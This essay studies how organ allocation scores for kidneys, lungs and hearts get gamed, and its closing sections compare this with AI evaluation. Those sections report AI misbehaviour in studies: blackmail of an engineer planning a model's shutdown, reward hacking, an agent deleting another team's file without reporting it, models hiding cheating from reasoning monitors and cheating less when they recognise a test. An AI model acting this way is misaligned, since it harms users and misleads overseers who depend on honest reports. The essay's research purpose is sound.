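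Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some doctors or hospitals access to a model and compares average patient outcomes with and without it. In organ allocation, the same kidney may be offered to several hospitals, so a refusal by a hospital that sees the score could influence the next hospital, even if that hospital doesn't see it. Randomizing donors would be better, because either every hospital offered a particular donor's kidneys would see the score or none would.

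Such a trial might not need to be very large. If hospitals decided on each kidney independently, about 1,100 kidneys in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5.8-point difference in non-use. The trial would need somewhat more because a donor's two kidneys are often both used or both unused. Surgeons could undermine the trial by calculating KDPI themselves from the published formula. OPTN would also have to decide how to handle kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, since patients must consent to those in advance.

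The trial would have to follow patients who remained on the waiting list as well as those who received transplants. If hospitals use more kidneys when the score is hidden, it should also track how long the additional kidneys last. If those kidneys usually give recipients more years of life than waiting would have, the score has been causing hospitals to waste good organs, but if they fail early, the refusals were probably justified.

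## Ways to make scores harder to distort

A randomized trial could show whether displaying a score harms patients, but designers may prevent some distortions before a score comes into use. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that machine learning will not fix heart allocation unless designers plan for how hospitals and OPOs will respond to the rules. Their position paper mostly proposes remedies without testing them. Some of these remedies have been tried in transplantation, while others are supported only by theory.

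### A score without steps

The OPTN adopted continuous distribution for lungs on March 9, 2023. Under this system, each candidate gets a Composite Allocation Score instead of a place in a tier. The score is a weighted sum of several factors, each of which can contribute up to a fixed share of 100 points. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original weights and a revised set that was in effect by mid-2026.

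| Factor | Original points | Revised points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival for one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival for five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a match hard to find | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
| Short distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Continuous scoring appeals to people worried about gaming because no single treatment lifts a patient over a threshold. In the earlier example of strategic classification, patients with an urgency of at least 60 out of 100 got priority worth 20 units. A continuous system would instead give 0.2 units for every point. If a hospital added 5 points by using a treatment that the patient didn't need, the patient would gain 1 unit, whereas the same treatment could add 20 units under the threshold system.

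| | Gain with a tier at 60 | Gain with a continuous score |
|---|---|---|
| Patient at 57 | 20 | 1 |
| Patient at 30 | 0 | 1 |

If the treatment has a burden of 3 units, the tier system gives the hospital a reason to treat the patient at 57, while the continuous score gives it no reason to treat anyone. But if the hospital can get the same 5 points for a burden of only 0.5, perhaps by choosing a favorable day for a blood test, doing so is worthwhile for almost every patient under the continuous score and only for those between 55 and 60 under the tier system. If every hospital does this, the ranking stays about the same and patients bear the burden for no benefit. If only some do, their patients move ahead of sicker patients at other hospitals.

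A continuous score therefore protects better against manipulation that is hard to carry out, such as inserting a heart pump, than against manipulation that is easy. A point also matters more where many candidates have similar scores, because a small rise then moves a candidate past more people. Anagnostides and colleagues accept that continuous scores soften the "cliff-edge" at tier boundaries but still allow the inputs to be misreported. The lung score includes points for needing ECMO, and *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation bridge to transplant* raises the possibility that those points change how often doctors use the machine.

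### Lungs since 2023

In the first year, the lung transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years, and the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant while waiting fell from 24 to 17, according to OPTN (2024). Six-month survival after transplant did not change, according to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*.

More donors would have produced some of this improvement under any ranking, and Hart and colleagues report a significant increase in the supply of lungs. A comparison over a longer period in RT Magazine suggests that the improvement began before the new score. The share of patients who died or left the list while waiting was 11.2% before 2017, 8.4% after the OPTN widened the sharing area that year, and 4.1% under the new score. The last fall is the largest, but shorter follow-up for the newest patients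 could exaggerate it.

The lung results provide little evidence about gaming because lung patients already had a numerical score before 2023, and continuous distribution mainly removed the hard boundaries of distance, age and blood type around it. Heart allocation would be a stronger test because its tiers depend on the treatments patients receive.

The OPTN had to correct the lung score within months. In July 2023 it learned that the simulations behind the policy had not screened out incompatible blood types, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. Patients with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, so the error hid how much competition they would face. A correction took effect on September 27, and the transplant rate for type O patients then rose. Some of the disadvantage may remain, since about 14.5% of type O donors' lungs still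 went to patients with other blood types in the two-year results (OPTN, 2025). In the same results, patients in diagnosis group B, mostly people with high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, were more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant, even when a board had approved an exception for them.

The simulations were still useful. A slide deck from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) gives a forecast that deaths within a year of listing would fall 40%, from 435 to 260. The 29% fall in the first year's rate used a different measure, but it was at least in the predicted direction.

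### More points for being nearby

The second correction is much more contentious. HRSA found in October 2025 that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had risen after the new score began. On November 20, the OPTN board voted to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15%, so that lungs would travel less and OPOs would have less reason to skip patients. The board used an emergency procedure that allowed the change to take effect before public comment.

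The change matters more than five points might suggest. Suppose a nearby patient gets all the available distance points and a faraway patient gets a fifth of them. Under the original weights, the faraway patient needed a lead of more than 8 points on everything else. Under the revised weights, the gap in distance points is 12, and every other point counts for slightly less, so the patient would need a lead of about 12.7 on the old scale. (This leaves out a simultaneous change in how the software converts miles into points.)

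The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) strongly opposed the change. It argued that skipping rises whenever organs are shared more widely, whatever kind of score ranks the patients, and that lung skipping had returned to its earlier level by the time of the vote. The OPTN's lung committee had voted unanimously to leave the weight alone while it monitored the trend, and the extra modeling it had requested was unfinished. A study described by RT Magazine found that giving distance more weight would lower the priority of hard-to-match patients, including those with type O blood.

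The critics have the better case on the evidence so far. A low rate of skipping is only a proxy for fair allocation, and the board moved points away from medical need to achieve it. If the new weights reduce skipping by ranking nearby patients higher, compliance will look better even if more patients with type O blood die waiting. The decision could still be right if long trips were causing lungs to go unused, but that would have to be shown separately.

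Plans for other organs have stalled. In July 2025, HRSA told the OPTN to pause all new work on continuous distribution, including for kidneys and hearts, until it had made progress on out-of-sequence allocation, according to HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025). HRSA announced no restart in its August 2026 update. One practical worry is that continuous distribution could increase the number of offers. A letter from HRSA (2025) cites a study in which lung offers rose by 59% after the new score began, and kidney offers already take too long.

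*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) criticizes the framework for assuming that a fixed weighted sum of a patient's features is enough. The best recipient for a heart may also depend on who else is waiting and which hearts are likely to become available soon.

### Better inputs and random audits

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend basing urgency more on facts that hospitals can't easily change, and less on devices and waiting time. Rewarding waiting time encourages centers to list patients early and doesn't help patients who deteriorate fast. Of the most urgent heart candidates from 2010 to 2024 who died on the waiting list, 13.7% died within a week of joining it.

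Removing an input also removes information. A patient on ECMO is in great danger, and a formula that ignored the machine might rank that patient too low. Blood tests are harder to fake, but MELD's reliance on them put women at a disadvantage. Measuring patients before treatment starts would be a sensible compromise, though some arrive too sick for doctors to wait.

Another approach is to make manipulation less worthwhile. Economists point out that a burdensome signal can separate urgent cases from others if only urgent patients find it worth sending. In medicine, however, urgent patients bear that burden too. An audit can place the burden on the hospital instead. Anagnostides and colleagues propose checking a random sample of cases and penalizing a center when a board finds that a device had no clinical justification. They consider audits necessary even with the requirement to document a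 patient's condition before using a balloon pump for priority.

Suppose an unneeded device brings a hospital a net gain of 10 units, and auditors check 5% of cases. If they always recognize an unneeded device, a hospital that uses one loses on average when the penalty is above 200 units. If they recognize only 30% of unneeded devices, the penalty has to exceed about 667 units. If auditors also wrongly fault 5% of the devices that patients did need, a penalty of 667 units means an expected penalty of about 1.7 units each time a hospital uses a needed device, and a cautious doctor may then withhold a pump from a patient in shock.

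In theory, even a few random audits can change behavior, but this has not been tested in heart allocation. The existing review boards' record is discouraging, because they approve nearly every exception request. The German dialysis cases also suggest that audits will work less well on judgments about a treatment than on facts that can be checked against records.

### Fixed triggers for kidneys at risk

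OPOs have skipped patients partly because each could decide when a kidney was at risk. Anagnostides and colleagues want fixed conditions for leaving the normal order, such as a limit on cold time combined with other factors. An OPO would then have to offer the organ openly, for instance to every center within a certain distance, instead of choosing a favored center.

The OPTN has been trying to write such a rule for kidneys since 2024. That spring, a task force proposed a trial of faster placement for kidneys with a KDPI of 75% or more (OPTN, *Accelerated Placement of Hard-to-Place Kidneys*, 2024). The trial would have ended if fewer kidneys were used or more failed early. The kidney committee then worked on a permanent national policy and approved a version for public comment in May 2025 by 11 votes to 0 (OPTN, 2025).

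An OPO would first have to offer the kidney to certain priority groups, including nearby children and patients who are extremely hard to match. It could then start fast placement if the kidney had been cold for six hours, or if at least two of these were true:

- The donor had had high blood pressure for more than five years.
- The donor had had diabetes for more than five years.
- The donor was 60 or older.
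- The donor's heart had stopped before recovery.
- Biopsies showed scars in more than 10% of the filters in both kidneys.

Software would leave out centers that had refused kidneys from at least 20 similar donors in the past year and transplanted none, even though other centers had used some. The remaining centers would all have one hour to respond, and the kidney would go to the highest-ranked patient whose center accepted it.

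The criteria do identify kidneys at risk of non-use. In 2023, the non-use rate was 63.9% for donors who met at least two of them, compared with 27.9% overall. But the criteria are broad for an exception, since 32.7% of the kidneys transplanted in 2024 would have qualified, including 6.4% of those with a KDPI of 20% or below. Even so, only 48.3% of that year's out-of-sequence transplants would have met the proposed definition.

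HRSA objected to the policy in a letter of July 30, 2025. Its most serious complaint was that nobody could reliably audit cold time, although six hours of it alone would qualify any kidney. It also feared that centers would mark every patient as eligible, that surgeons would receive thousands more notifications, and that the policy would reduce non-use but worsen patients' long-term results. It also said that the software for some of the filters did not exist.

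According to the committee's August minutes, published by OPTN (2025), the system permanently logs when it sends each electronic offer, and the two sets of filters together should remove 59.1% of offers. But the vice chair conceded that an offer made by phone might leave no record. Members disagreed about requiring electronic offers. One surgeon accepts kidneys by phone that coordinators at the same center have already declined on screen, so banning such calls could waste organs. Another member defended the six-hour limit because the chance of placing a kidney drops steeply at about that point.

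That drop explains why the committee chose six hours, but a fixed limit creates an incentive to delay. An OPO whose kidney has been cold for five hours might slow its ordinary offers to qualify for the faster route. The filters could also preserve a center's old habits, because once it stops receiving offers of older kidneys, it can't show that a newly hired surgeon would accept them. The committee recognized this problem and let centers turn the filters off, at least until it had heard from the public.

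HRSA's representative told the committee about one OPO whose non-use fell after it stopped most of its skipping and followed the list. This single case suggests that some OPOs may need a fast route less often than they think. The pathway was still under development in 2026, when HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reported that a new working group had submitted another draft. Meanwhile, the board can approve temporary trials of fast placement until the end of 2026, according to OPTN (2025).

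### Asking several hospitals at once

Sending an offer to many centers at once saves hours, and it may also limit herding because no center sees the others refuse first. *Counterbalancing Learning and Strategic Incentives in Allocation Markets* (Kang, Koren and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a version with voting. In the model, a kidney is either good or bad for everyone. Each hospital makes its own imperfect assessment. It gains 1 unit from accepting a good kidney and loses 1 from accepting a bad one. If hospitals decide one at a time and the first two refuse, the kidney goes unused, however many of the others would have judged it good.

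Kang and colleagues instead propose offering the kidney to a batch with an odd number of hospitals. If a majority say yes, the kidney goes to one of them, chosen at random. If not, the offer moves to another batch, which must usually be larger because the failed vote suggests the kidney is of lower quality.

Suppose again that half of all kidneys are good and each assessment is right 70% of the time. Offering kidneys to one hospital at a time leads to the right outcome, using a good kidney or leaving a bad one, in 70% of cases. A single vote among three hospitals raises this to 78%, and a vote among five raises it to 84%. With seven, the method fails because votes no longer reveal hospitals' opinions. A hospital that thinks the kidney is bad can safely vote yes, since it will receive the kidney only if at least three others liked it.

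Kang and colleagues prove that some honest voting scheme beats one-at-a-time offers whenever a hospital's assessment is more reliable than assuming the kidney is good. Voting can't help when most of the kidneys are good and the assessments are poor.

The model is much simpler than real allocation. It has only one kidney, so nobody refuses it in the hope of a better one next week, and it assumes that the same kidney suits a patient of 30 and a patient of 70. Choosing the winner at random would also ignore waiting time. The OPTN's proposal avoids that by giving the kidney to the highest-ranked patient, but that proposal involves no vote, so Kang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. Centers would also know that the kidney had qualified as hard to place, which could deter them from accepting it. HRSA suggested testing batch offers on many kinds of organs, ideally in a randomized trial,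 which would be far more informative than introducing them only for the riskiest kidneys.

A simpler step would be to tell hospitals how many of a kidney's refusals were deliberate. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) points out that a kidney at position 200 has not necessarily had 199 deliberate refusals, because filters decline many offers automatically. A surgeon who reads the position as a count of rejections will underrate the kidney.

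*Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) uses randomness for a different purpose, to give every region a reason to keep sharing organs. In its proposed system, each patient enters a single lottery at registration, which sets their tier on a fixed priority list. Later treatment couldn't change the result, but hospitals might try to register a patient again after a bad result.

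### Limits on refusing and registering

Anagnostides and colleagues also suggest rewarding centers with credits for accepting offers, or penalizing them for refusing too many viable organs. The measure of offer acceptance already does some of this. Forcing centers to accept offers would go further, but they acknowledge that it would face considerable obstacles and would help only if the ranking were better. If the ranking produced a bad match, forcing a surgeon to accept it would be worse than a delay.

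Another tentative proposal is to let each patient register at only one center. Among heart candidates from 2010 to 2024, 2.2% registered at two or more centers. Of these, 80.4% received a transplant and 0.9% died waiting, compared with 73.1% and 5.9% of the other candidates. Part of the difference arises because patients must survive long enough, and be well enough to travel, to register a second time. Still, patients who can afford a second evaluation gain access to a separate supply of hearts. A ban would end that advantage, but it would do some harm to patients who are hard to match and have a medical reason to look farther away.

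### Asking people what matters

Data alone can't determine the weights in a score, such as how much priority for children should count against distance. For continuous distribution, the OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process to ask the public about the weights. Participants see two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more if all else is equal. The method then finds the weights that best fit the answers. If someone considers urgency twice as important as survival after transplant, and survival twice as important as distance, the weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

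Anagnostides and colleagues object that "all else equal" rarely holds, since sicker patients also tend to do worse after surgery. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, and nine attributes require 36. Participants may also answer in their own interest. Staff at a small rural center may say that distance matters little because wider sharing would bring them more organs, while staff at a large urban center have the opposite incentive.

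Their deeper objection is that the exercise has participants weigh means when they should weigh ends. In a tentative survey on hearts, participants gave 13.9% of the weight to having been a living donor. It is hard to know why. They may have wanted to reward generosity or encourage more donation, and few could have known how the weight would affect deaths on the waiting list. For lungs, the weight for past donors had almost no effect on deaths, because fewer than ten past donors joined the list in the first 18 months.

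Anagnostides and colleagues would instead ask people how they value outcomes, such as fewer deaths, more life-years or equal access, and have a computer search for the rule that best achieves them. This divides the work better, because patients and donor families have as much right as surgeons to say what the system is for, but no special ability to predict the effect of a weight. However, people can exaggerate their preferences about outcomes too, and the computer's predictions could go wrong once hospitals change their behavior, as SRTR's simulations have.

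The paper answers two broader objections. One is that doctors who use a device to raise a patient's status may be correcting a crude formula, and rigid rules would stop them from doing so. The other is that designing incentives has hard limits. A theorem shows that every reasonable voting rule can be manipulated, designers may not know what OPOs want, and hospitals that don't understand a rule may try to game it anyway.

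Anagnostides and colleagues agree that these concerns are legitimate and respond that policies should be tested extensively before they begin. They point to kidney exchange, in which software finds swaps among pairs of patients and incompatible living donors. Clinicians came to trust these algorithms even though they can't follow the details. They also cite government auctions of radio frequencies, where careful design made the results much more efficient.

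Those examples show that such designs can work in practice, but they are less convincing on medical judgment. A company that overstates a license's value in an auction may have to pay for the mistake, whereas a hospital that overstates a patient's urgency gains a heart and harms a patient it has never met. Exceptions would therefore still be necessary for patients whom the formula scores incorrectly, but a board should review them before the transplant whenever there is time.

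## What the organ evidence shows about AI

Developers of AI systems rely on measurable stand-ins too. They train a model by rewarding it for passing tests or for giving answers that raters like, and they compare finished models by their scores on standard tests. The organ cases suggest an argument for worrying about this, with four premises:

1. The number that people optimize is a proxy for what they want.
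2. The people or systems under evaluation can change the number more cheaply than they can change the target.
3. The more that depends on the number, the more effort goes into changing it.
4. Once a score is in use, it shapes the data that people later use to check it or replace it.

If all four premises are true, the score will tend to improve faster than the target, and the gap between them will become harder to see in the records. But some of the premises are false for some organ scores, so they may not hold for every AI system either.

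### How good the proxy is

Every score in organ allocation is a proxy. Narayanan and colleagues argue that some practical difficulty almost always prevents designers from measuring what they really care about. That is mostly true of AI systems too, with exceptions. A chess program can be rewarded for winning, which is the target itself. But a coding model rewarded for passing a set of tests can write code that passes them and is still wrong.

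The size of the gap between a proxy and its target matters more than whether a gap exists, and a proxy that works in one setting can fail in another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw a proxy fail this way when it tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company generated example conversations and filtered them for training. One filter checked only that the assistant hadn't misbehaved. Another used the preference model, a separate model whose scores normally serve as the reward for good answers. The conversations chosen by the preference model made worse training data than those that passed the simple check. Kutasov and colleagues believe the model was poorly calibrated for this kind of situation. Of the four Goodhart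 mechanisms, this is closest to the extremal one, in which people use a proxy outside the range where it worked.

### Whether the number moves more easily than the goal

A transplant center can't change a donor's age, and an organ procurement organization can do little about death records. But a false report of dialysis could add 13 points to a German patient's MELD score without any change in the liver. The premise that a proxy is easy to manipulate is therefore true only of some inputs, and a score may combine these with others that are nearly fixed.

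Both the developer of an AI model and the model itself can change its test score. The developer can train the model on material that resembles the test, and the model can exploit a flaw in the test while taking it.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how much a developer can gain this way. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as those in their test. After they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant behaved well, its rate of misbehavior on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common.

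Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this training, showed a similar pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

The same research also improved both the score and the behavior behind it by training a model on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice did as well on the test as training on about 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on the audits. This is like the transplant center that improves its survival grade by hiring a pharmacist who catches rejection early. A developer couldn't have told from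 the test score alone which kind of improvement had occurred.

Models can also cheat without the developer's help, by getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

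AI models that faced the same scenarios cheated at very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. An easy shortcut was clearly not enough on its own to make a model cheat. OPOs also responded differently to the same incentive. Every OPO could have gained by sending more pancreases to research, but research pancreases fell as a share of counted organs at 19 of 58 OPOs.

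The UK's AI Security Institute got a more alarming result when it tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). This is consistent with Gray Swan's low figures, because a model that cheats in only 1% of runs has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

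### Raising the stakes

The best evidence from organ allocation that stakes matter comes from rewards that were introduced or removed, such as those for treating liver patients in intensive care and putting heart patients on temporary pumps. The evidence is weaker for survival grades, because non-use of kidneys kept rising after CMS dropped its threshold. Outside medicine, Anagnostides and colleagues cite research showing that investment fund managers change how much risk they take as the end of a reporting period approaches.

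For a model in training, the stakes are the rewards and penalties that determine how it changes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. This was the wrong measure to penalize, because developers read that text to find out whether a model is cheating.

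Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions give a fair count of the cheating, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent cases rose from 11 to about 46, while open cases fell from 89 to about 80. A developer who watched only the vocabulary would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

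This run was small and not part of any production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of its cheating stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. Few of the organ studies have such a close comparison.

It is less clear how a finished model responds to being told that it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that offered an obvious way to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had a flawed grader but was not designed as a trap.

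The post describes a few days of work and calls its results tentative. If they hold up, a model's low cheating rate on a safety test could partly reflect its ability to recognize the test. This might be true of Fable 5.2's 4.1% in Gray Swan's results. Similarly, the recorded rate of out-of-sequence allocation may have fallen partly because some OPOs changed how they coded it.

### Data that a score has already influenced

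In heart allocation, the balloon pump apparently became a less accurate sign of urgency once its use gave patients a higher status. Medical decisions can also distort a model's data before anyone deploys the model. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. Researchers noticed the problem in time. The case illustrates the danger of a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts, but it doesn't show how often deployed models cause such harm.

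Language models have a further source of feedback because they learn from published text, including text about tests of earlier models. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on Claude models whose initial training took place before Anthropic published its blackmail test, so those models couldn't have read about it. Developers can't assume that newer models haven't. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, but OPTN could not easily keep secret a formula that decides who gets an organ.

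Stories about AI may also affect how models behave. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude learned part of its bad behavior from science fiction about badly behaved AI. They trained a model on made-up stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The result makes their explanation more plausible because it shows that such texts can change behavior, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the original problem.

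### Learned models in transplantation

Transplant systems already use many models fitted to data, although most are ordinary statistical formulas. Narayanan and colleagues call the British liver score "AI" in the sense that it comes from data and is too complex for doctors to work out in their heads. A commenter objected that calling Cox regression AI is itself a kind of snake oil. Whether the model affects real decisions matters more than whether it is called AI.

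| Model | What it estimates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| KDPI | How soon a donated kidney will fail | In use for US kidney offers |
| Survival models in the US lung score | Survival with and without a transplant | In use for ranking patients |
| British Transplant Benefit Score | Years gained from a liver within five years | In use, with a redesign planned |
| SRTR's model of offer acceptance | How many offers an average center would accept | In use for grading centers |
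| SRTR's simulated hospital decisions | Whether a center would accept a given offer | In use for testing proposed policies |
| Neural networks for kidney survival | Which of two recipients' kidneys will last longer | Research |
| Automated design of heart policies | Which ranking rule gives the best results | Research |
| Image analysis of organs kept on a machine outside the body | Whether an organ is still fit to transplant | Proposal |

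Kidney exchange software mainly searches for the best set of swaps, which is different from learning to predict an outcome.

Anagnostides and colleagues suggest a much larger role for machine learning, in which a model could decide when an OPO should leave the normal order and which center or patient should then get the organ. They know of almost no research on this. Such a model might help, since OPOs' decisions to skip patients have been inconsistent. But it would depend on up-to-date information about the organ, some of which the OPO might supply. If delay made the model more likely to approve a skip, an OPO could gain by waiting, just as it could under a fixed limit on cold time.

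They also propose better risk adjustment for grading centers, and models that estimate what would have happened to patients whom a center refused to list or removed from its list. These could fill a gap in the current grades. But a center's reasons for rejecting a patient often don't appear in the data, so a more powerful model would have the same selective labels problem as a simple one.

Secrecy would make such models harder to game, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that doctors may fall back on worse practices if they distrust a grade they can't understand. Patients also need to be able to check how a score treats them, as Sarah Meredith did with the British liver score.

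### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that hospitals respond to a score, whereas training uses a score to partly shape the model itself. Suppose a coding model tries a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and the shortcut always passes the tests, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the odds of a shortcut rise fivefold each round, because shortcuts succeed five times as often as honest work.

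| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |

This could happen without any plan to cheat. The model in this example solves 20% of its tasks honestly, so the developer's checks would have to catch at least 80% of shortcuts to keep them from passing more often than honest work. If the model could already solve half its tasks honestly, catching half of the shortcuts would be enough. The pressure to cheat is therefore greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model. The example leaves out that real training is more gradual and also improves honest skill.

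Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring such pressures in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Cheating may also spread beyond the tasks where it was rewarded. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

A surgeon who uses a balloon pump to gain priority for a patient still knows what a patient in shock looks like, and can stop when the reward disappears. A model might keep taking shortcuts after its developer has fixed the test, because training has already changed how the model behaves. The danger may therefore be greater with AI than in the organ cases. But developers can correct a model by retraining it, perhaps on a small collection of well-written advice, while no regulator could change every heart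 surgeon's habits that way.

Policymakers usually wait years for the results of a new allocation rule, and they can't rerun the same year under a different rule. An AI developer can repeat a task many times and change a single line of the instructions, which makes it much easier to find out what caused a change in the model's behavior. But every copy of a model shares its faults, while transplant centers respond differently to the same incentive, as they did after the 2018 heart reform.

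A model often writes out its reasoning, so investigators can sometimes see more of how it made a decision than they can with a surgeon choosing a pump. The Google run suggests that developers could lose this advantage if they penalize what they read in that reasoning. Hospitals also have records that other people produced for other purposes, such as the treatment records that German auditors could check. But an AI agent may produce both the work and the only account of how it did it, so developers need logs that the agent can't alter.

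Law and professional norms also restrain doctors in ways that have no exact equivalent for models. A model can't pay a fine or lose a medical license, so legal penalties have to fall on the company that builds or uses it. Many doctors would refuse to put a patient at risk to gain a higher rank, whatever the chance of getting caught. The lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests suggest that training can make models refuse some shortcuts too, but a test of 25 scenarios is a much narrower basis for trust than a doctor's years of supervised practice.

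### A flawed score may still beat discretion

The best reply to the four-premise argument is that it compares scores with perfection, when the real alternative is often a person deciding without a score, which may be worse. Narayanan and colleagues, who are generally critical of using predictions to make decisions about people, accept much of this reply for liver allocation. They note that thousands of patients may be candidates, decisions must be quick and human judgment doesn't scale. Doctors used to choose recipients without much formal reasoning or accountability, whereas a written formula lets everyone argue about its criteria.

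Follow-up studies found that the British liver score saved more lives than the system it replaced. But national sharing of livers began at the same time, and the old system already used a formula for the severity of liver disease, so the studies don't clearly show that scores work better than judgment.

The allocation of out-of-sequence kidneys is a more direct warning about discretion, because these kidneys went more often to people with private insurance, which is not a factor in the official ranking.

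Even a heavily gamed score can contain useful information. In the earlier example of strategic classification, a rule meant to select the most urgent 40% of patients selected 60%. If a hospital had organs for 40 of 100 patients and chose at random among the 60 who qualified, about 27 organs would go to truly urgent patients. A lottery among all 100 would give urgent patients about 16. Doctors working without the score might do better than 27, but that would need evidence.

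Waiting for a better score can also lead to deaths. Narayanan and colleagues mention *Voices in the Code*, a book about how patients and others helped to design a US kidney allocation system. Members of the public found flaws the designers had missed, but the process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place.

The same reasoning applies to tests of AI systems. According to InternetUA, most public information about the safety of AI models comes from their developers. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios can't cover everything an agent might do, and some models may recognize them as tests. Even so, a customer choosing between a model that cheats in 1% of runs and one that cheats in 60% is better off knowing those figures than relying on the developers.

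This defense is stronger for scores used to compare models than for scores used as training rewards. A buyer misled by a flawed comparison may still notice bad work later, but a flawed reward can change the model itself and, as in Google's accidental run, damage the evidence that would have exposed the problem. Google gives that result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.
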